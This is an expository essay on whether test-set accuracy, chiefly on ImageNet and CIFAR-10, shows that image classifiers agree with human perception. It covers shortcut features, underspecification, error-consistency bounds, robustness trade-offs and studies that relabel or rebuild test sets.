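# Whether Test-Set Accuracy Shows That Machine Classifiers Agree with Human Perception

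## What test accuracy measures and what agreement with human perception means

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "cow" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure shows the network labelled pictures and adjusts the numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels. Developers hold back some labelled pictures from training and usually judge the classifier by its test-set accuracy, the share of those pictures for which its answer matches the label. People supplied the labels by looking at the pictures, which raises the question of whether a high score shows that the classifier sees the way people do.

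Two classifiers that sort photographs of cows from photographs of camels could each get 95 of 100 test pictures right while relying on different features. The first might use the animal's outline, while the second uses the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The background is a good predictor in this collection because most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The two scores are identical, but a photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish the classifiers, because the first would still answer "cow" and the second would answer "camel".

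The second classifier is plausible. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "beach", "water" and "seashore" but no animal. This alone does not prove that the service relied on grass to recognize cows, since the sea may have kept it from detecting the cow. But Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, cite the reverse error, in which a network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

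A feature is any property of an input, such as outline or grass, that a classifier or a person can use to decide the input's class. Grass is also a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

### From labelled pictures to a score

Researchers usually make a test set by randomly splitting a large collection of labelled pictures into two parts. They train the classifier on one part and use the other only for the final test. This helps detect memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training pictures would do badly on new ones. The method also assumes that both parts come from the same data distribution (the probabilities with which different pictures occur). If nine in ten cows stand on grass in the training part, about nine in ten will in the test part too.

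For a test set of $N$ pictures, where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label on file and $f(x_i)$ the classifier's answer,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the answer and label match and 0 when they do not, so the formula counts matches and divides by $N$. If the shared-distribution assumption holds, the result estimates the probability of a match on a new picture from the same source. This estimate is precise when the test set is large. At 90% accuracy on 50,000 pictures, for example, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points. But the formula uses only answers and labels, so it does not measure how the classifier reaches its answers. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a lookup table would do just as well if reproducing labels were the whole aim.

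They also trained a small network on a toy problem, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The problem can be solved by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Accuracy on test drawings with the same arrangement can't show which of these rules the network uses. The network had learned to use location, which the experimenters discovered only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy dropped to chance.

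The rearranged drawings were out-of-distribution, meaning that the distribution behind the training and test sets would rarely or never produce them. Less artificial images can be out-of-distribution too. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animals at the locations used in training and 41% at new locations in the same region. People are not always better than classifiers on unfamiliar input, however. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that recent models beat humans on some kinds of corrupted image.

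### ImageNet

Much of the evidence on this question comes from the part of the ImageNet collection used for a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its make-up from 2012 on: 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures (a second held-back set, for checking work in progress) and 100,000 test pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because those labels are secret, the ImageNet accuracy that researchers quote is mostly accuracy on the validation pictures.

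Each picture has one label, which is a problem when it shows both a strawberry and an apple. To address this, the organisers used top-5 scoring, in which the classifier names five classes and is counted as right if any of them matches the label. Top-1 scoring, the formula above, accepts only the first choice.

The competition changed in 2012, when a convolutional network won it. This kind of network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can detect an edge or a patch of fur anywhere in it, and stacks many layers of these filters. Vision transformers, which came later, divide the picture into patches and compute what each patch contributes by weighing it against all the others. Vision-language models, such as chatbots that accept photographs, train on images and text together and can classify or describe a picture using language. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026)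 reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the classification contest ended.

### Why a high score came to stand for human-like vision

The labels are one reason. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read the definition of a class, looked at candidate pictures and voted on whether each contained such a thing. A picture entered the collection only with a convincing majority. So a classifier that matches the label on file has, most of the time, matched something that several people accepted. (They accepted a name that someone else had proposed, which is less than naming the object unprompted.)

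The other reason is that machines reached the human score. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people take the test. One practised on 500 pictures and then made 5.1% top-5 errors on 1,500 test pictures. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, made 6.8% on the same pictures. The other person practised on only 100 and made 12.0% errors on a smaller sample, nearly half of them because the right class, one of a thousand, had not come to mind. Soon afterwards He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported 4.94% and claimed to be the first to surpass human level. That human level was one diligent person's 5.1%, on a test where knowing dog breeds helps. People called such scores "super-human", although He and colleagues themselves warned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday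 objects.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "same strategy assumption" for the inference that a machine with a human-like score uses a human-like method, and they trace this assumption back to research on animals. According to one psychologist, rats in a maze seemed able to distinguish subtle shades of colour, which was surprising given their eyesight, but they were telling the paints apart by smell.

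In 2011 the ImageNet organisers tested this assumption by adding a task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object. They wanted to see whether it had learned the object's appearance rather than its surroundings. For things that are very large in real life, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, the best entries named 96.4% correctly but named and located only 73.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that distinctive backgrounds were helping with the names. The inference isn't certain, because a bridge may also just be hard to box, but this is the same problem as with the grass, and it appeared in the benchmark's own results.

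### Four things that agreement can mean

"The model agrees with people" can mean at least four different things.

Agreement with human perception can mean that the model gives a picture the same label that people give it. This is the kind of agreement that test-set accuracy comes closest to measuring, but test sets cover pictures from only one distribution and allow only one correct label for each. When people look at a badly blurred animal, some may answer "zebra" and others "can't tell". In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 134 human answers for each uncertain picture, including refusals, and compared the distribution of the model's answers with that of the human answers.

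Two observers agree in their errors when they get the same pictures wrong. The usual measure, error consistency, corrects for the overlap that their accuracies would produce by chance. In ImageNet's human test, the first annotator and GoogLeNet had similar scores on the 1,500 pictures they both classified. Both were right on 1,352, both were wrong on 30, and only one was right on the other 118. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about five pictures. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, although wrong labels in the dataset may account for some of it. The annotator and GoogLeNet still each made most of their mistakes on pictures the other got right.

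A model can also agree with people in features, meaning that it classifies images by the same properties they do. Answers on ordinary test pictures do not reveal this, so researchers have to alter the pictures or probe the network. Agreement in features depends as much on which properties a network ignores as on which it uses. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, constructed images that a network represents internally almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. For ordinarily trained networks, people mostly saw no resemblance between the two. Conversely, an adversarial perturbation is a small change, computed to mislead a particular network, that changes the network's answer while people notice little or nothing. Adversarial training, which uses images altered in this way to make a model resist such changes,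 brought the networks in this study much closer to human judgment. But the training recipe that came closest typically reduced accuracy somewhat, so on this evidence agreement in features can rise while test accuracy falls.

Finally, agreement in similarity structure concerns which pictures count as alike. Experimenters can show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and check whether that picture is also furthest from the other two in the network's internal representation, as in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). They can also collect similarity ratings for many pairs of pictures and correlate the human ranking of those pairs with the model's, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

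A classifier can show the first kind of agreement, matching labels, without the other three. Suppose a person and the grass classifier both label a photograph of a cow in a pasture "cow". If the cow is painted over with grass, the person changes the answer but the classifier does not, because the two were using different features. If a camel replaces the cow, the classifier makes an error that no person would make. If the task is to pick the odd one out from the original photograph, an empty meadow and a cow on a beach, the person picks the meadow, while a classifier that represents little besides the ground picks the beach. A test set containing only the original photograph would count the classifier's answer as correct without detecting any of these differences.

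People also disagree with one another, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given how much people differ. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used the error consistency between human observers as this kind of benchmark. They tested 45 models, including current vision-language models, on recognising objects from filled silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten human observers, but only four of these were as consistent with the observers in their errors as the observers were with each other. The study covered one task with 80 images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar gap on distorted pictures, where people shared errors with each other more than with almost any model, and infers that the models use different visual features. That is plausible, but it is an inference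 from the second kind of agreement to the third.

Such inferences need care, because the kinds of agreement are only loosely connected in practice. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 measures of likeness to human or other primate vision across 80 models. Some measures used behaviour and others used brain recordings. The average correlation between measures was 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 models, the similarity between model and human maps of important image regions did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Ahlert and colleagues say their interpretation assumes the measures are sound, and some may be poor, but either way a model's rank on one measure only weakly predicts its rank on another.

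## What theory says about accuracy and agreement

A test set is an incomplete sample in two ways. Its score has some chance error, because another random draw from the same source would have produced a slightly different score. The test set also has missing coverage, because some kinds of picture hardly occur in the source. A larger test set from the same source reduces chance error but does not fix missing coverage.

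### Chance error and missing coverage

If a classifier gives the label on file for a share $p$ of all pictures in the source, its score on $N$ randomly chosen pictures has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p=0.9$ and $N=50{,}000$, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, as given earlier, so the score would fall within about 0.26 points of the true 90% 19 times out of 20. Four times as many pictures would halve the standard error.

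To see why missing coverage behaves differently, suppose that a share $q$ of the pictures in the source show something unusual, such as a cow on a beach. The overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$a = (1-q)\,a_{\text{usual}} + q\,a_{\text{unusual}}$$

A classifier that gets every unusual picture wrong therefore loses at most $q$ in accuracy. If one picture in a thousand shows a beach cow, the loss is at most 0.1 points, which is less than the standard error above. Collecting more pictures from the same source does not change this, because beach cows would still make up one picture in a thousand. Five million pictures would include about 5,000 beach cows, compared with about 50 in 50,000 pictures, so a researcher who thought to do so could score them separately. This is impossible if the source has no beach cows.

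D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a held-out test to a contract that covers a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Enlarging a dataset usually doesn't remove its shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Many shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

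### How much agreement a score guarantees

Within the test distribution, accuracy does guarantee some agreement between people and a model, and simple arithmetic gives the amount. Let people be right on a share $h$ of the images and the model on a share $m$, and let $b$ be the share on which both are right. Then only the people are right on $h-b$, only the model is right on $m-b$, and both are wrong on $1-h-m+b$. None of these shares can be negative, so

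$$\max(0,\;h+m-1)\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min(h,m)$$

The share $A$ on which both are right or both are wrong is $b+(1-h-m+b)$, or $1-h-m+2b$. Inserting the smallest and largest possible $b$ gives

$$|h+m-1|\;\le\; A\;\le\;1-|h-m|$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, state the same limits for any two observers.

| People right | Model right | Least possible $A$ | Greatest possible $A$ |
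|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

If people and the model are each 95% accurate, $A$ is lowest when they never misclassify the same image. If their mistakes were unrelated, $A$ would be 90.5%, the chance level that error consistency corrects for. For the practised annotator and GoogLeNet in ImageNet's human test, the lowest and highest possible values of $A$ were 88.1% and 98.3%, and the actual value was 92.1%.

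The same limits apply to how often people and the model give the same label, provided $h+m$ is at least 1. Two observers who are both right about an image have given it the same label, but if both are wrong, their labels may differ. If people and the model are each 99% accurate, they must give the same label on at least 98% of the images. A high score is therefore good evidence that they agree on labels for images from the same source.

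If a model and people are both 95% accurate, the share of images that both get wrong can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether people share all, some or none of the model's mistakes.

Even if a classifier and people gave the same labels and made the same errors, they could still rely on different features. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which go through different steps but always return the same sorted list. They conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

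The limits apply only if $h$ and $m$ come from the same distribution as the pictures in question. For pictures that the test source never produces, the classifier's answers can be anything without affecting its score. If the new pictures do occur in the test source but more rarely, a weaker guarantee holds. If no kind of picture is more than $c$ times as common in the new collection as in the old one, an error rate of $e$ in the old collection can grow to at most $c\times e$ in the new one. With an error rate of 5%, this guarantee is worthless once $c$ reaches 20, because the limit is then 100%.

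### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose that 95% of the animals in the collection of cows and camels stand on their usual background and the other 5% stand on the other species' usual background. The classifier that uses only the background gets the first group right and the second wrong, so it scores 95%. Another classifier, which uses only the animal's shape, also scores 95% because it errs on 5% of the images for reasons unrelated to the background, such as blur.

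If every cow instead stands on sand and every camel on grass, the background classifier scores 0% and the shape classifier still scores 95%. Animals on the wrong background have gone from 5% of the collection to all of it, a 20-fold increase that is just enough to raise the background classifier's error rate from 5% to 100%.

The original test set did contain evidence of the difference. On the 5% of images with unusual backgrounds, the background classifier was always wrong and the shape classifier was right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy averages over images with usual and unusual backgrounds, but a researcher who had recorded each image's background could have compared the two groups. This comparison would have been impossible if every animal had stood on its usual background.

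In this example the two rules are equally accurate, but a small change gives the advantage to a classifier that also uses the background. Suppose that the shape is clear in 90% of the images, where it always gives the right answer, and useless in the other 10%. A classifier that uses only shape has to guess on that 10%, so it again scores 95%. A classifier that uses the shape where it is clear and the background elsewhere would score $0.9+0.1\times0.95$, or 99.5%, but would drop to 90% with the backgrounds swapped.

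Using the background in this way can be reasonable, and people do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but that missing context affects people's answers much less than networks'. So agreement in features depends on both which features a classifier uses and how much weight it gives each one.

### When the most accurate rule relies on weak features

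Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a toy model in which the pull away from the obvious feature is much stronger. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

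The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted from zero by a small amount $\eta$ toward the correct label.

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of any one feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time. Averaging the features leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. In general, the accuracy of this rule is $\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it exceeds 99% when $\eta=3/\sqrt d$.

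A classifier that uses only the strong feature can be at most 95% accurate. One that uses only the weak features is 99.87% accurate, and adding the strong feature in the best possible way raises that only to about 99.95%. Training for accuracy will therefore produce a classifier that relies almost entirely on the weak features.

The model contains no people, but Tsipras and colleagues connect it to human perception through perturbations too small for people to notice. Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This barely changes the strong feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$. But it moves the mean of the weak features to $-0.03y$, so the rule that averages them is right only about 0.1% of the time.

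They also prove that any classifier with an accuracy of $1-\delta$ on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ against this attack, so one that scores 99% normally scores at most 19% under attack. In ordinary data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones about 5% of the time, and a classifier that scores above 95% must follow the weak features in some of those cases. Under attack, the same contradiction occurs about 95% of the time, and the weak features are then misleading. The factor of 19 is the ratio of these two rates. More data does not help, because even a classifier based on complete knowledge of the probabilities would have this weakness.

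The toy model assumes that no classifier is both accurate and robust, but people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. In a small test on real data, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Including more of these pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

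Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, reviewed the wider evidence and found the question open. They describe experiments in which networks learned usable but brittle features from photographs, as the toy model predicts. But they also cite constructed data distributions in which robustness and accuracy rise together, and studies in which extra training data narrowed the gap. Nanda and colleagues found that the training recipe closest to human judgment typically lowered accuracy somewhat, which is consistent with the toy model but doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable.

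A robust network can also disagree with people. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that a network can become too robust, giving the same answer even after a visible change has made the picture look like something else to people. The toy model is proof that maximising accuracy can lead a classifier away from the features people use, but how often this happens with photographs is an empirical question.

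### Many rules with the same score

In the toy model, the classifier relies on the weak features because they give higher accuracy. In the first version of the cow and camel example, both rules are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, then determine which one it returns.

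They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Many pairs of values therefore fit the counts equally well, yet some predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

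D'Amour and colleagues trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

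On average, two of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet pictures. At their accuracy of 75.9%, the limits derived above would have allowed up to 48%. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, two networks disagreed on 51% of the pictures. Part of this increase is expected, because the networks were right on only 26% of ObjectNet, and two networks that are both wrong can still disagree when there are many wrong labels. The choice of classes also explains part of it, since disagreement was already 24.5% on ImageNet pictures from the classes that both collections share. A statistical test gives better evidence of systematic differences. It found that the networks' ObjectNet scores varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain, which was not true of their ImageNet scores.

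A larger network with more training data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Its 30 versions averaged 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs of versions disagreed on 6.4% of the ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of the ObjectNet pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues did not compare these networks with people. But a random seed has nothing to do with human vision, and some of the networks did much better than others on pixelated images. If people's answers on such images resemble one network's more than another's, we cannot learn which from test-set accuracy. The networks date from 2020, and no result here shows how large the effect is in the latest models. In Athreya and Malladi's newer results on silhouettes, most models were more accurate than people but did not match their errors, which also suggests that accuracy does not establish agreement.

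A shortcut can persist because it improves the score or because the score does not rule it out, and the difference matters in practice. D'Amour and colleagues call the first case a structural failure. The toy model is an example, because a classifier there must lose accuracy to use the strong feature. When a failure instead comes from underspecification, the same training may already be able to produce an equally accurate classifier with the desired features. Developers could then add a requirement that selects it, with little or no loss of accuracy.

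### Why training settles on some features

However, training is more likely to produce some of the rules that fit the data than others. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that the errors of differently designed convolutional networks overlapped even more than those of different people. The way these networks learn must therefore favour certain features.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their experiments, each example contained a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. This adds no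 information about the label, so an ideal classifier would be unaffected.

The researchers compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier for the same data. When the shortcut was available enough, networks could rely on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input, reliance exceeded the best possible classifier's by more in networks with more layers. Linear networks, which only add and multiply by fixed weights, showed little of this bias, but it appeared in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

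They also derived the direction of the bias mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the strengths of two features in the input, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ measure how far each feature separates the classes. If $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ measure how sensitive the network is to each feature's strength, then

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

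The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of strength and separation. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a separation of $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu=1.04$. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature when that feature is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other. A linear network is always equally sensitive to both. The proof relies on several approximations, including a small spread within each class, and gives only the direction of the bias. The experiments provide the evidence for its size.

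Hermann and colleagues then made images that each contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape helped predict the class, and the sizes of the shapes varied. When the two colours were equally predictive, a convolutional network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even when its colour was less predictive. This could explain why classifiers rely on grass, since the background usually takes up more of a photograph than the animal.

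They tested that idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how reliably the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background matched and fell where they conflicted. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures, which suggests that its size and colour helped make it so available.

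In practice, a feature's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that a shortcut became more available as this correlation increased. Most of the birds in Waterbirds are land birds, and this imbalance acted as an additional shortcut. When several shortcuts are present, the measure can miss one that the network learns later, so a list of a network's most available features may be incomplete.

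Geirhos and colleagues explain why a network that has learned the grass may not go on to learn the animal's shape. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once a simple feature makes the correct labels probable, the penalty is small, and training does little to make the network learn anything else. The network's design also affects which features are easy for it to extract, and these need not be the features that are easy for people. The fully connected network could learn the position of stars and moons because it treats each location separately, whereas a convolutional network would have been unable to use this shortcut.

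### Assumptions that would make accuracy a sound proxy

Two assumptions are enough to infer agreement in labels from test-set accuracy, using the limits derived above. The recorded labels must match what people would answer, and the pictures of interest must come from the test distribution or one close to it.

High accuracy alone does not show that a model and people make errors on the same pictures. It would if pictures that are hard for people were also hard for the model, but error consistency is supposed to measure whether that is true. Without that assumption, accuracy would have to be so close to 100% that the remaining errors no longer mattered.

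A high score would show agreement in features only if every classifier that the training procedure could return with that score used the features people use. This assumption fails under underspecification when a different rule scores as well as the human one, and in the toy model when a different rule scores higher. A test could support the assumption if it included enough pictures for which the human features and the alternatives indicate different labels. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to build such tests: scoring subgroups separately, changing the source of the pictures, or altering single pictures and comparing the answers. Each method can rule out alternatives that someone has thought of, but others may indicate the same labels as the human features on every picture in the test.

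Accuracy doesn't imply agreement in similarity structure either, because labels specify only which pictures belong to the same class. A classifier could label every picture correctly and still represent cows as more like buses than like camels. The convergence hypothesis is the conjecture that networks that perform well on broad enough tasks come to represent the world in the same way as each other and as people. If it is true, accuracy on such tasks would be evidence of agreement in similarity structure.

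Some people who treat accuracy as a proxy for agreement mean only that, among the models developers build, the more accurate ones tend to agree more with people. The arguments above don't rule this out. As models improve, they might happen to learn human-like rules, even though other rules could reach the same score. The claim could also hold for one generation of models and fail for the next, so testing it requires measuring accuracy and agreement on the same models, and repeating the measurements as models change.

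## Test sets collected and labelled again

A test-set score depends on which pictures are in the test set and how they are labelled. In 2019 and 2020 several groups checked both for ImageNet, by collecting new pictures with the old procedure and by asking people to label the old pictures again. They found that the ranking of models by accuracy stays mostly the same on a new test set, but that the labels reflect what people see less accurately than someone relying on the scores would assume.

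### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". They tried to make the new sets differ from the old ones only by chance. CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection sorted by keyword, so they traced each picture to its keyword and drew 2,000 unused pictures, keeping the keywords in the same proportions. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under closely matched instructions, and kept 10,000.

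Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% |

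Chance can't explain drops of this size, since a score on 10,000 pictures is uncertain by only about one point. Another suspicion was that researchers had fitted their models to the test pictures. For years they had compared designs on the same pictures and kept whatever scored best. If this had inflated the scores, the newer models, which came out of more such comparisons, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact they gained more. The ImageNet scores lay close to the line

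$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

On the line fitted to the ImageNet results, a model that scores 70% on the original pictures would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% would score 68.6%. The slope for CIFAR-10 was steeper, at 1.69. Recht and colleagues concede that fitting to the test set could have caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, which would not affect the slope.

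The more likely cause was the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the class. They assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set from one pool and checked all the labels by hand. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set when tested on the pictures workers had selected most often, which had an average frequency of 0.93. They scored 3.2 points lower on the version with an average of 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on the version with an average of 0.73, which was closest to the original set's 0.71.

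Even this match may have been slightly inaccurate. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so selection frequency is a noisy estimate, and some pictures that seem as clear as the originals just got extra votes by chance. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that attributes the drop to a statistical bias in the replication. If the new pictures were less clear, we might expect people to do worse on them too.

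### People on the new pictures

Recht and colleagues ran a small test of this on CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled a mix of the pictures that the models had most often got wrong, 500 from the original set and 115 from the new one. The students averaged 77.2% on the original pictures and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the original set and five on the new one. Recht and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it covers only ten easy classes.

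ImageNet is a harder test for people because they have to know a thousand classes. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues therefore trained five of the paper's authors to tell the classes apart. The five practised on pictures outside the test, wrote a guide to easily confused classes, and could look at 100 training pictures per class while they worked. Each then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new pictures. An answer counted as right if it named anything the reviewers accepted as present.

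The five labellers scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original pictures, and none of their scores changed by more than a point on the new ones. All 72 models lost accuracy. One labeller who had not seen the test pictures before scored 95.7% on the original set, about the same as the best model's 95.5%. On the new set, which its makers had tried to make equivalent to the original, the labeller scored 94.8% and the model 89.6%.

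People and models also found different classes hard. The people had the most trouble with dogs. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, one labeller scored 99.1% on the original pictures and 99.8% on the new ones, while the best model scored 95.0% and 89.1%. Shankar and colleagues also found that all five labellers did better than the models of 2015, which undercuts the claim made that year that machines had surpassed people on ImageNet. But the labellers were unusually well prepared and spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture, so the study doesn't show how well someone would do at a glance.

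### More than one right answer

Shankar and colleagues had to accept several answers per picture because ImageNet records only one. ImageNet's workers had voted on each proposed class without knowing what the other classes were, which makes some wrong labels easy to accept. A worker who sees a feather boa and is asked whether the picture shows a quill may well say yes, and Beyer and colleagues found such a picture labelled "quill". The procedure also ignores other objects in the picture. In one example from Shankar and colleagues, a groom and a woman's gown fill the foreground, but the label is "picket fence".

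For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators several candidate labels together for 10,000 validation pictures. More than a fifth of the pictures, 2,156, contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one named by ImageNet's label. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2% of the pictures they reviewed had more than one correct label. Some of the extra labels are duplicates, since ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

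A model that labels the wedding picture "groom" agrees with people, but top-1 accuracy counts that label as wrong. Multi-label accuracy corrects this by counting any acceptable label as right. For the models Shankar and colleagues tested, it was a median of 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy was a median of 7.4 points higher still, but it is too lenient, because a model can be marked right on a turtle picture by listing all five turtle classes.

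Tsipras and colleagues also had annotators judge the models' answers directly. They measured how often people accepted a model's answer as present in the picture, and how often it matched what people had chosen as the main object. On both measures, the best models did almost as well as ImageNet's own labels. More accurate models also made fewer mistakes that people found blatant.

The first measure is lenient. For nearly 40% of the pictures, annotators who were asked about one class at a time accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's, and untrained people can't tell two dozen breeds of terrier apart. The second is stricter, but people's choice of main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80% of the pictures. Scoring nearly as well as ImageNet's labels on these measures is therefore a modest standard, but it does show that many recorded errors were answers people would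 have accepted.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled nearly the whole ImageNet validation set. Six models proposed labels, and when the models and the original label did not all agree on a picture, five people judged up to eight of the labels side by side. The researchers then looked at pictures where a model's label differed from ImageNet's and exactly one of the two was acceptable. The unacceptable label was usually the model's for older models, but more often ImageNet's for the best recent ones.

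The original labels can also make a model look better than it is. Pictures filed under "desktop computer" usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. A model that picked at random among the acceptable labels would match ImageNet's label on 29.9% of these pictures, but two of the best models matched it on 71.1%. They had apparently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to record. Tsipras and colleagues report that annotators often took the military uniform to be the main object in pictures filed under "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, yet models still answered "pickelhaube". Training favours that answer because uniforms often appear in pictures filed under "pickelhaube", while the helmets rarely appear in pictures filed under "military uniform".

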